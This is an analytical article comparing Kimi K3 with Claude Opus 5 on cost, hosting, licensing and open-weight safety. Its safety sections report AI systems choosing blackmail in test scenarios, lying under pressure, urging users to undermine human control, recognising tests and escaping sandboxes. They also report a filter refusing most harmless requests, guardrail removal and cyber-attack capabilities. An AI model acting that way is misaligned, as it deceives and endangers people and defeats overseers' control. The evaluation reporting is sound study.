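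Caching matters most for agents, which send the whole conversation back to the model on every turn. Suppose an agent gets a 20,000-token assignment and works for 50 turns. On each turn the model writes 1,000 tokens and its tools return another 1,000. By the end the model has written 50,000 tokens and read 3.45 million, of which only 118,000 were new. With caching, the job would cost $2.10 on K3: $0.35 for the new input, $1.00 for the cached input and $0.75 for the output. The same job would cost $3.65 on Opus 5 with caching, and $11.10 on K3 without it.

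K3 costs 58 percent as much as Opus 5 here, close to the ratio of their list prices, because both models do the same amount of work in this example. In practice the amount of work differs, and cost can grow faster than the number of turns. A model that takes 100 turns instead of 50 writes twice as much but reads more than three times as much, because each extra turn rereads a longer conversation.

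Artificial Analysis measures cost per task, the average price of having a model complete one task in the index. At max effort, K3 was always cheaper than Opus 5, but the price difference varied widely.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | K3 as a share of Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $3 / $15 | $5 / $25 | 60% |
| Cost per task, index v4.1 | $0.94 | $2.03 | 46% |
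| Cost per task, index v4.3.2 | $2.00 | $5.86 | 34% |
| Cost per task, AA-Briefcase | $10.57 | $17.79 | 59% |

Artificial Analysis paid $3,658 to run the complete v4.3.2 index on K3 and $7,275 to run it on Opus 5. K3 cost less even though it generated more output, 161 million tokens against 140 million. At list prices, that output cost about $2,400 for K3 and $3,500 for Opus 5, which leaves about $1,200 and $3,800 for input. Opus 5's input cost about three times as much as K3's, although its input prices are at most about twice as high. Opus 5 must therefore have processed more input tokens or had a smaller share of them cached. It probably took more turns, as it did on AA-Briefcase.

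Cost per task also changes with the index version. Opus 5's cost per task rose from $2.03 on v4.1 to $5.86 on v4.3.2 and $11.82 on v5, while Anthropic's prices stayed the same. The newer tests have longer tasks. A cost per task, like a score, therefore needs to be given with its index version.

K3 is expensive for an open-weight model. Moonshot had charged $4 per million output tokens for K2.6, about a quarter of K3's price. On v4.1, Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the end of July, a smaller DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, scored 50 at less than $0.03 per task. A chart that Willison reproduced shows K3 at low effort costing about ten times as much as V4 Flash, with a similar or lower score. Among proprietary models, K3's closest competitor on price was GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $0.10 more per task and scored two points higher.

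### What the same money buys

The comparisons so far use both models at max effort, which is the most expensive setting for Opus 5. The v4.3.2 figures also include the cheaper settings.

| Model and effort level | Score, v4.3.2 | Cost per task | Cost of the full index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max | 51 | $5.86 | $7,275 |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 50 | $4.88 | $5,868 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 48 | $3.61 | $4,332 |
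| Claude Opus 5, medium | 45 | $2.19 | $2,732 |
| Kimi K3, max | 44 | $2.00 | $3,658 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 39 | $1.10 | $1,561 |

K3 at max effort scored 44 at a cost of $2.00 per task. Opus 5 scored one point higher at medium effort for 19 cents more per task, and five points lower at low effort for 90 cents less. A straight line between those two Opus 5 results also passes through 44 at $2.00. At equal cost, the two models were therefore equally good on this version of the index, and K3's lower price per token gave the customer no advantage.

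Opus 5's last few points on the index cost the most. Raising its effort setting from low to medium added six points and $1.09 per task, or about 18 cents per point, while raising it from xhigh to max added one point and 98 cents per task. Running it at xhigh instead of max saves a sixth of the cost.

Opus 5 compares better with K3 on the cost of running the full index than on cost per task. At medium effort, it completed the whole index for $2,732, about a quarter less than K3. Cost per task weights each test as the index does, whereas the full cost counts every question, including thousands of short factual ones. The more relevant figure depends on whether a customer has a few long jobs or many short questions.

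On AA-Briefcase, the private test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 at high effort cost $10.41 per task, 16 cents less than K3. Opus 5 also took less than half as long and rated 63 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 59 percent of comparisons between the two.

### Nearly an hour per task

K3 took 56.4 minutes on average to finish an AA-Briefcase task. This was one of the longest times Artificial Analysis had recorded on the test, and about two and a half times as long as Claude Fable 5 took. Opus 5 took 36.2 minutes at max effort and 25.7 at high.

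K3 spends most of its time generating tokens. It produced 120,000 per task, nearly three times as many as K2.6. Artificial Analysis later measured K3's speed on Moonshot's API at 38 tokens per second, and at that rate 120,000 tokens take about 53 minutes. Opus 5 runs at about 55 tokens per second.

Most of the cost is for input. K3's 120,000 output tokens cost $1.80 at $15 per million, so the other $8.77 of its $10.57 bill must have been for input, which the model reread over 83 turns. Opus 5 took 103 turns at max effort. Price lists are therefore a poor guide to the cost of agents, because the output price, the most prominent number, accounted for only a sixth of K3's bill. A provider that serves more of the conversation from its cache can save the customer more than one with a slightly lower output price. Moonshot reports a cache hit rate above 90 percent for coding on its own API. At exactly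 90 percent, input costs an average of $0.57 per million tokens instead of $3.

K3 is slow partly because of how Moonshot serves it. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, reports 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 Nvidia GB300 chips. Speculative decoding raised that to 370. In this technique, a small draft model guesses the next several tokens and K3 checks them all in one pass, keeping the guesses up to the first one it rejects. Code is fairly predictable, so K3 advanced about 4.7 tokens per pass on coding tasks, compared with 2.6 on creative writing. Few providers would offer such speeds at the normal price, because chips set up to answer each user quickly serve fewer users in total.

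### Running K3 on one's own hardware

K3 is the only one of the two models that outsiders can run themselves, but its size makes that difficult. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes.

That figure follows from the number format. Moonshot stores the experts in MXFP4, which uses four bits for each parameter plus an eight-bit scaling factor that 32 parameters share. This comes to 4.25 bits per parameter:

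- The experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters. At 4.25 bits each, they need about 1.445 terabytes.
- The rest of the model, about 57 billion parameters, mostly stays in the 16-bit BF16 format and needs about 0.115 terabytes.

The total of 1.56 terabytes has to fit in the graphics chips' memory, with space left over for the conversations.

A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of such memory, and vLLM's developers write that K3 "can barely fit" in one. Eight of the older B200 chips have at most 1.54 terabytes, slightly less than the weights alone take up, so K3 needs 16 of them. K3 also runs on eight of AMD's MI355X chips, according to vLLM's deployment recipe, which recommends several machines for production traffic.

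The spare memory limits how many people can use a server at once. When spread over eight B300s, the weights take up 195 of the 288 gigabytes on each chip, leaving 93. According to figures from LMSYS, every chip in a simple setup also keeps its own copy of the conversation data from K3's full-attention layers. At 29 gigabytes for a million tokens, the server can hold three conversations of that length, or about 30 of 100,000 tokens. Dividing the data among the chips raises these limits but requires more communication between them.

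For efficiency, Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, joined by fast connections that carry tokens between them. The model also works on far fewer. Spreading the 896 experts in a layer across 64 chips instead of eight reduces the number each chip holds from 112 to 14, which frees memory for many more simultaneous users.

Renting chips to run K3 is easier than buying them. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s, an older chip that vLLM's developers had not listed as suitable. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. The 32 chips rent for $64 per hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. For $64, K3 could complete six AA-Briefcase tasks through Moonshot's API, so renting the chips is cheaper only for someone who has more than six such tasks to run every hour, and only if the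 chips can handle that many.

A university department could rent enough chips for a day of experiments with Kimi K3, and a bank or a government agency could buy a suitable server. Dell lists one of its B300 machines as compatible with K3. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* says that only a handful of companies can assemble the computing power to serve the model, which is too pessimistic for private use, although serving the general public does take a cloud company. Private users like these would host K3 themselves to keep their data in-house or to modify the model. Self-hosting saves money mainly for companies with heavy and steady use.

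### The same model from different hosts

Most people who want K3 therefore buy access to it from a host. On the day the weights came out, seven providers offered it through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price. All seven start from the same weights, but the models they serve may differ.

Hosts can save money by rounding the weights further, limiting the length of answers or changing the software that does the calculations. They also make mistakes in the software that converts a conversation into the exact token format the model was trained on and picks out tool calls from the model's output. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one such mistake with Kimi K2, in which the software left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. K2 then continued the conversation as plain text when it should have called a tool. An agent built on that host would have failed even though the weights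 were fine.

Moonshot trained K3 with its earlier reasoning always in its context, and warns that its answers can become very unstable if the software doesn't send all of that reasoning back on the next turn. vLLM's recipe notes that K3 occasionally writes a tool call in a format its own parser doesn't expect, and suggests checking each call and retrying if the format is wrong.

Moonshot AI was concerned about accuracy on third-party hosts before K3. Its *Benchmark Best Practice*, written for K2.6, tells testers to use the official API because some others show "noticeable accuracy drift". That advice also brings Moonshot customers, but the company published a tool that anyone could use to check the hosts, which it describes in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*.

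An independent check arrived on 4 August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index. An endpoint is one host's API for one model. The company runs the official weights on its own rented or owned chips as a reference, gives the same tests to every endpoint and reports each result as a percentage of the reference. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, Artificial Analysis' description of the method, lists three tests with equal weight:

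| Test | Skill | Questions | Attempts at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-500 | calling tools correctly | 500 | 3 |
| HLE-250 | difficult academic reasoning | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | reasoning over about 100,000 tokens | 25 | 25 |

An endpoint's index is the average, over the three tests, of its score as a percentage of the reference's score. One bad setting can lower it a lot. A host of GLM-5.3 got 7.6 percent on HLE-250, where the reference got 63.6, because it cut answers off at 16,384 tokens, before the model had finished reasoning. That is 12 percent of the reference's score, which lowers the index by 29 points even if the host matches the reference on the other two tests.

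Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers 103 endpoints for six open-weight models, measured in October and early November. For 24 endpoints, the whole 95 percent confidence interval lay below the reference score of 100. Chance alone would put only two or three faultless endpoints in that group, so most of the 24 must have real faults. The usual causes were limits on output, shorter reasoning, badly handled tool calls and time limits that cut off long answers. Rounding weights to fewer bits mattered less than one might expect. All three hosts that served GLM-5.3 Flash with four-bit weights matched an eight-bit reference.

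K3 did better than most. Ten of its 12 endpoints were in line with the reference and two were below it. Their scores ranged from 91.0 to 101.5. For GLM-5.3, ten of 26 endpoints were below the reference, and the lowest scored 67.2. K3's experts already come in a four-bit format, so hosts have less to gain from compressing them further. However, "in line" is a lenient standard. The intervals extended about 4.3 points in each direction on average, so an endpoint that loses 3 percent of the model's accuracy would usually pass.

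The worst K3 endpoint lost 9 percent. If the same loss applied to the Intelligence Index, K3's August score of 60 would have been about 55, and its gap to Opus 5 would have grown from three points to eight. The choice of host can therefore affect the score more than the choice between the two models. Outside testers can't run the same check on Opus 5, which Anthropic, Amazon and Google all sell, because they don't have the weights needed to build a reference.

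### The Kimi K3 License

Moonshot AI published K3's licence with the weights on *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The licence begins much like the MIT License. Anyone may use, copy, change, further train, redistribute and sell K3 without paying a fee, as long as they include the copyright notice and obey the law. Two further conditions apply to large businesses.

The first condition covers what the licence calls "Model as a Service", which means giving others access to a language model with control over its inputs, settings or training data. An ordinary API is the main example. A company in this business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, including revenue unrelated to K3. The second condition requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly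 revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

| Who uses K3 | What the licence requires besides the notice |
|---|---|
| A law firm of any size, for its own staff | nothing |
| A start-up selling API access, with $5 million in yearly revenue | nothing |
| A cloud company selling API access, with $1 billion in yearly revenue | an agreement with Moonshot |
| A company with no API business, whose K3-based app has 120 million monthly users | the name "Kimi K3" on display |
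| A customer of Moonshot's API or of a certified partner | nothing |

K2's licence had only the display rule, with "Kimi K2" as the name to display. Moonshot called it a modified MIT License, but dropped that description for K3 and added the condition for API businesses and the exemptions for internal use and certified partners. Willison credited Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

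Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the new condition's $20 million threshold "comically low" and says that almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. Moonshot can therefore collect a share of what other companies earn from a model it gives away. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* adds that other major customers had received similar terms, and that the companies had not yet agreed on how to audit token counts.

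These fees may explain why hosts did not undercut Moonshot in July. Competing hosts usually push the price of an open-weight model down towards the cost of running it. A host that owes Moonshot 30 percent keeps $10.50 of every $15, so it can't profitably match Moonshot's price unless it runs K3 for less than $10.50.

Customers of a host may also have to accept rules that the licence doesn't contain. Databricks, which sells access to Kimi models as part of its data platform, forbids customers from using the models or their output to build or distill a competing AI system. Someone who downloads K3 directly may do this.

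## What downloadable weights mean for safety

Databricks can cut off a customer who breaks its rules on Kimi models, because the customer's requests pass through its servers. Nobody can cut off a person running a private copy of K3. Many safety measures also work only while a company controls the user's access to the model.

### What a developer gives up

The developer of a hosted model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and add safeguards outside the model, such as Anthropic's fallback for hacking requests, its registration rule for the models best at hacking, and its bans on abusive accounts. The developer can also monitor use, which is how Anthropic traced the alleged distillation campaigns. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it can change or withdraw the model for every customer at once.

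A developer that publishes the weights keeps these powers only over its own service. Moonshot can filter requests to its API and release a corrected K3, but people who prefer the old version can keep it. The only protection on a private copy is what the model learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can weaken that through further training. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the West Point military academy, people can probably remove the guardrails of every open-weight model, which could make a release irreversible.

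But hosting a model doesn't guarantee that it is well protected. In July, the research group FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four proprietary models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI did not include K3. The developers of Grok and Gemini can still repair their safeguards, and an attacker would then have to start again.

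The Intelligence Index measures capability, not safety, and none of its tests checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. AutomationBench-AA gives zero for breaking a prohibition, but the prohibitions are rules for office tasks. A model that complied with every harmful request could still score 63, and better hacking skills might even raise its score, because Terminal-Bench includes security tasks.

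Artificial Analysis launched a separate Safety Index on 1 December. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, because a model that refused everything would get a top score on a test of refusals alone. The first rate counts for more. Four of the five tests are public, and the company wrote the fifth, which checks whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias.

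The Safety Index tests proprietary models through their developers' APIs, with whatever filters the developers use, but runs open-weight models locally without filters. Artificial Analysis chose to run open-weight models this way because a motivated attacker would. A score for Opus 5 would therefore describe Anthropic's whole service, while a score for K3 would describe only the model. K3 would be safer than its score implied on a host with good filters, and less safe if someone had retrained it to comply with harmful requests.

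### How good K3 is at hacking

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, published the most detailed government assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It gets partial credit for milestones such as crashing the program or reading and changing its memory. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any program the attacker wants.

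"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not given in the text |
| Arbitrary code execution | not given in the text | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
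| Average step reached on the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | not given in the text | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at it, but clearly worse than the leading American models. It was close to the best proprietary models on the Intelligence Index, but not at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. This is a guess, but it would make some sense if K3 had learned from Claude, because Claude's safeguards would have kept most exploits out of the answers K3 was trained on.

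For someone planning an attack, the gap is smaller than it appears in the table. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but paying customers get the models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking the network.

K3's single complete attack matters too, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, 22 independent attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. But real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, and contained a route its designers had deliberately left open. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

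The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own machines and reached a similar result. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, of the open-weight models the company had tested, K3 was the first to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it. K3 made some progress on FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find new vulnerabilities in real software, but solved none of its challenges. Irregular thinks K3 trails the best proprietary models more in reliability over long operations than in security knowledge.

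### What K3 refuses, and where

The government assessment covered only K3's hacking ability. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined its behavior by comparing two ways of using K3 in August. One was Moonshot's own service, with a filter in front of the model and reasoning switched on. The other was the official weights hosted by the company Together, with no filter and reasoning switched off.

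| Measure | Moonshot's service | Weights on Together |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or blocked unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Refused or blocked harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Chose blackmail in an invented scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score under pressure to lie | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade a user to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

The harmless requests in this kind of test, such as a question about how to kill a computer program, are worded to sound dangerous, and Moonshot's filter evidently blocked too many of them. It also returned empty answers to 93 percent of the questions in a biology test. The model itself distinguished harmless requests from harmful ones much better, and it was about as resistant as GPT-4o to a fixed set of prompts designed to get around refusals.

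These results seem to contradict the finding that K3's safeguards did not stop it from hacking, probably because the tests differed. Agarwal asked single questions and gave K3 no tools, while the institutes had K3 work as an agent on technical tasks. K3 apparently learned to refuse openly harmful questions but not attacks presented as programming jobs.

The last three rows are harder to interpret. Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning setting together, so the audit can't separate their effects. The higher rate of blackmail might come from switching off the reasoning, which gives the model less chance to reconsider. K3 also recognized that it was in a test in 91 percent of the blackmail runs on Together, and it might behave differently if it believed the situation was real. In two other invented scenarios, it never leaked secrets or let a person die. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose blackmail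 in 98 percent of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, so publishing weights doesn't by itself determine how a model behaves.

K3 correctly answered 88.9 percent of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could be misused, compared with 85.0 percent for GPT-4o. That is a small improvement over a 2024 model, and answering multiple-choice questions is far from being able to make a weapon. Agarwal concludes that the remaining risk from K3 lies mainly in the spread of knowledge and in what people later train it to do, rather than in its behavior as released.

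The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that the American security firm Frontier Security saw K3 escape a sandbox from Britain's AI Security Institute. The firm's founder blamed missing guardrails and called K3 "a very good hacking model". Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also escaped test environments in the preceding weeks, and some of them then broke into other organizations' systems, which K3 did not attempt. The escape is therefore weak evidence that K3 is harder to contain than its proprietary rivals.

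The response to such an escape does depend on who controls the weights. Anthropic can change how Claude runs for all its customers or shut it down. Everyone who runs a copy of K3 has to build a secure environment for it, and Moonshot can't shut down a copy that gets out of control.

### Attacks with open models in the autumn

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, advises organizations on defending themselves against "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct a language model through an attack. Developers originally wrote these programs so that companies could test their own defenses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers had combined the frameworks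 with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

The quoted explanation does not name K3 or any other model. Attackers who want a cheap model are unlikely to choose K3 first, since it costs far more per task than most open-weight models. The explanation also mentions resellers, which means that some attackers were using hosted models, probably including proprietary ones, through illicit accounts. The post is therefore good evidence that criminals already use open-weight models, but not that K3's release caused the rise.

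The agency added that the attacks had changed in speed, scale, persistence and cost, but that they exploited no new weaknesses and the AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. An organization that could once install a security update a month late without consequences now takes a greater risk by doing so.

### How long defenders have

People who worry about open weights often argue that they give defenders less time. When a proprietary model can find a new kind of flaw, its developer can give defenders access first while safeguards hold attackers back. Once an open-weight model can do the same, attackers can use it without those safeguards. The AI Security Institute wrote that defenders have "a short window to prepare" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the gap between the controllable frontier and the "lawless" open one is shrinking.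 In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October.

Six months is enough for a browser maker to fix a flaw and send out the update, but it may be too short for a hospital with old equipment that nobody maintains. The NCSC found that attackers were succeeding with weaknesses that defenders had already had plenty of time to fix, so a longer lag alone would not have protected those victims. But cheaper attacks reach more of the organizations that never fixed those weaknesses.

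Moonshot has since adopted its own time-based rule. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed* that the company does not want its open weights to extend the limits of AI's hacking ability. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that customers had already been using for at least three months.

Moonshot also tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before it released the weights. It had noticed that the skill grew as it scaled up the later training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed that material, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained on everything. For each task, the models received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts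 to achieve arbitrary code execution. The version trained on everything succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version on 81.0 percent.

The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still succeeds about four times out of five, so an attacker would hardly notice the difference. The skill seems to come largely from general programming ability, which Moonshot didn't want to remove. Someone with suitable data could also train some of the lost skill back in. The experiment is still useful because developers rarely publish a comparison with and without such a measure, but Moonshot used an internal test, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly.

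### What open weights offer in return

Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Such a team can run K3 on its own machines without sending confidential code to another company. K3 is also less likely to refuse the work. A security tester who asks Opus 5 to prove that a flaw is exploitable triggers the fallback to an older model, while K3 will attempt the task. But attackers benefit from the same willingness, and defenders can apply for registered access to stronger proprietary models.

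Downloadable weights benefit researchers more clearly. Irregular could run K3 on its own hardware. Agarwal could compare the model with and without Moonshot's filter only because another company was free to host it. Without that comparison, the 70 percent of harmless requests that failed on Moonshot's service would have looked like excessive caution in the model. Before the weights came out, Moonshot's hosting setup allowed the British and American institutes to run only some of their tests. Outsiders need Anthropic's permission to examine Opus 5 without its safety system.

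The other benefit is competition. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, advises Britain not to copy any American restrictions on Chinese models, because a ban would most hurt British firms that can't afford the largest American laboratories' fees. It cites an estimate from the investment firm A16Z that about 80 percent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". A16Z invests in start-ups and OpenAI sells proprietary models, so both have money at stake.

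A ban would also do little about misuse of K3 itself. Law-abiding companies would stop using it, and criminals already have the file.

### Does K3's size keep it out of the wrong hands?

Running K3 requires a server with more than 1.5 terabytes of graphics memory, which few criminals own, and retraining a model usually takes even more hardware. K3's size is therefore some protection against people who would run it at home. But a single well-equipped group could remove the safeguards and then sell access or post the altered weights.

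Hosting companies weaken the limit further, because their customers need no hardware of their own. One of the institutes' network attacks, capped at 100 million tokens, would cost roughly $70 at Moonshot's prices if K3's shares of cached input and output were the same as in ordinary agent work. The 22 attempts that give a 90 percent chance of success on the simulated network would then cost about $1,500. A host can monitor its customers and ban them, as Anthropic does, but it has to choose to. Together was serving K3 without a filter in August.

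Most people can use K3 only through an identifiable hosting company, so governments could reach most users by regulating those companies. The Combating Terrorism Center proposes such rules, along with tests before each release of how well a model's safeguards resist removal. Rules for hosts would not reach a hostile government or a rich criminal group with its own servers. They would work better for K3 than for a small model that runs on an ordinary computer.

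That advantage may not last, because cheaper models catch up quickly. In September, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, two points below K3, and cost $0.25 per task compared with about $2.00 for K3. Even if K3's size makes it harder for attackers to use, they can use another model with nearly the same general ability.

### Rules on releasing weights

The American measures aimed at Moonshot concern how it makes its models. The sanctions threat was about distillation, and the 19 November rule is about access to advanced chips. Neither forbids publishing or downloading weights. The American institute that tested K3 published its findings, and Moonshot released the weights on schedule four days later.

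China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers and simplifies licensing for other open-source exports. K3's weights had been public for almost three months by then, so the exemption would appear to cover them. It would not cover an unreleased Kimi model. If the final list includes such models, Moonshot might need a licence to publish the weights, and Chinese officials could block the release before anyone could download them.
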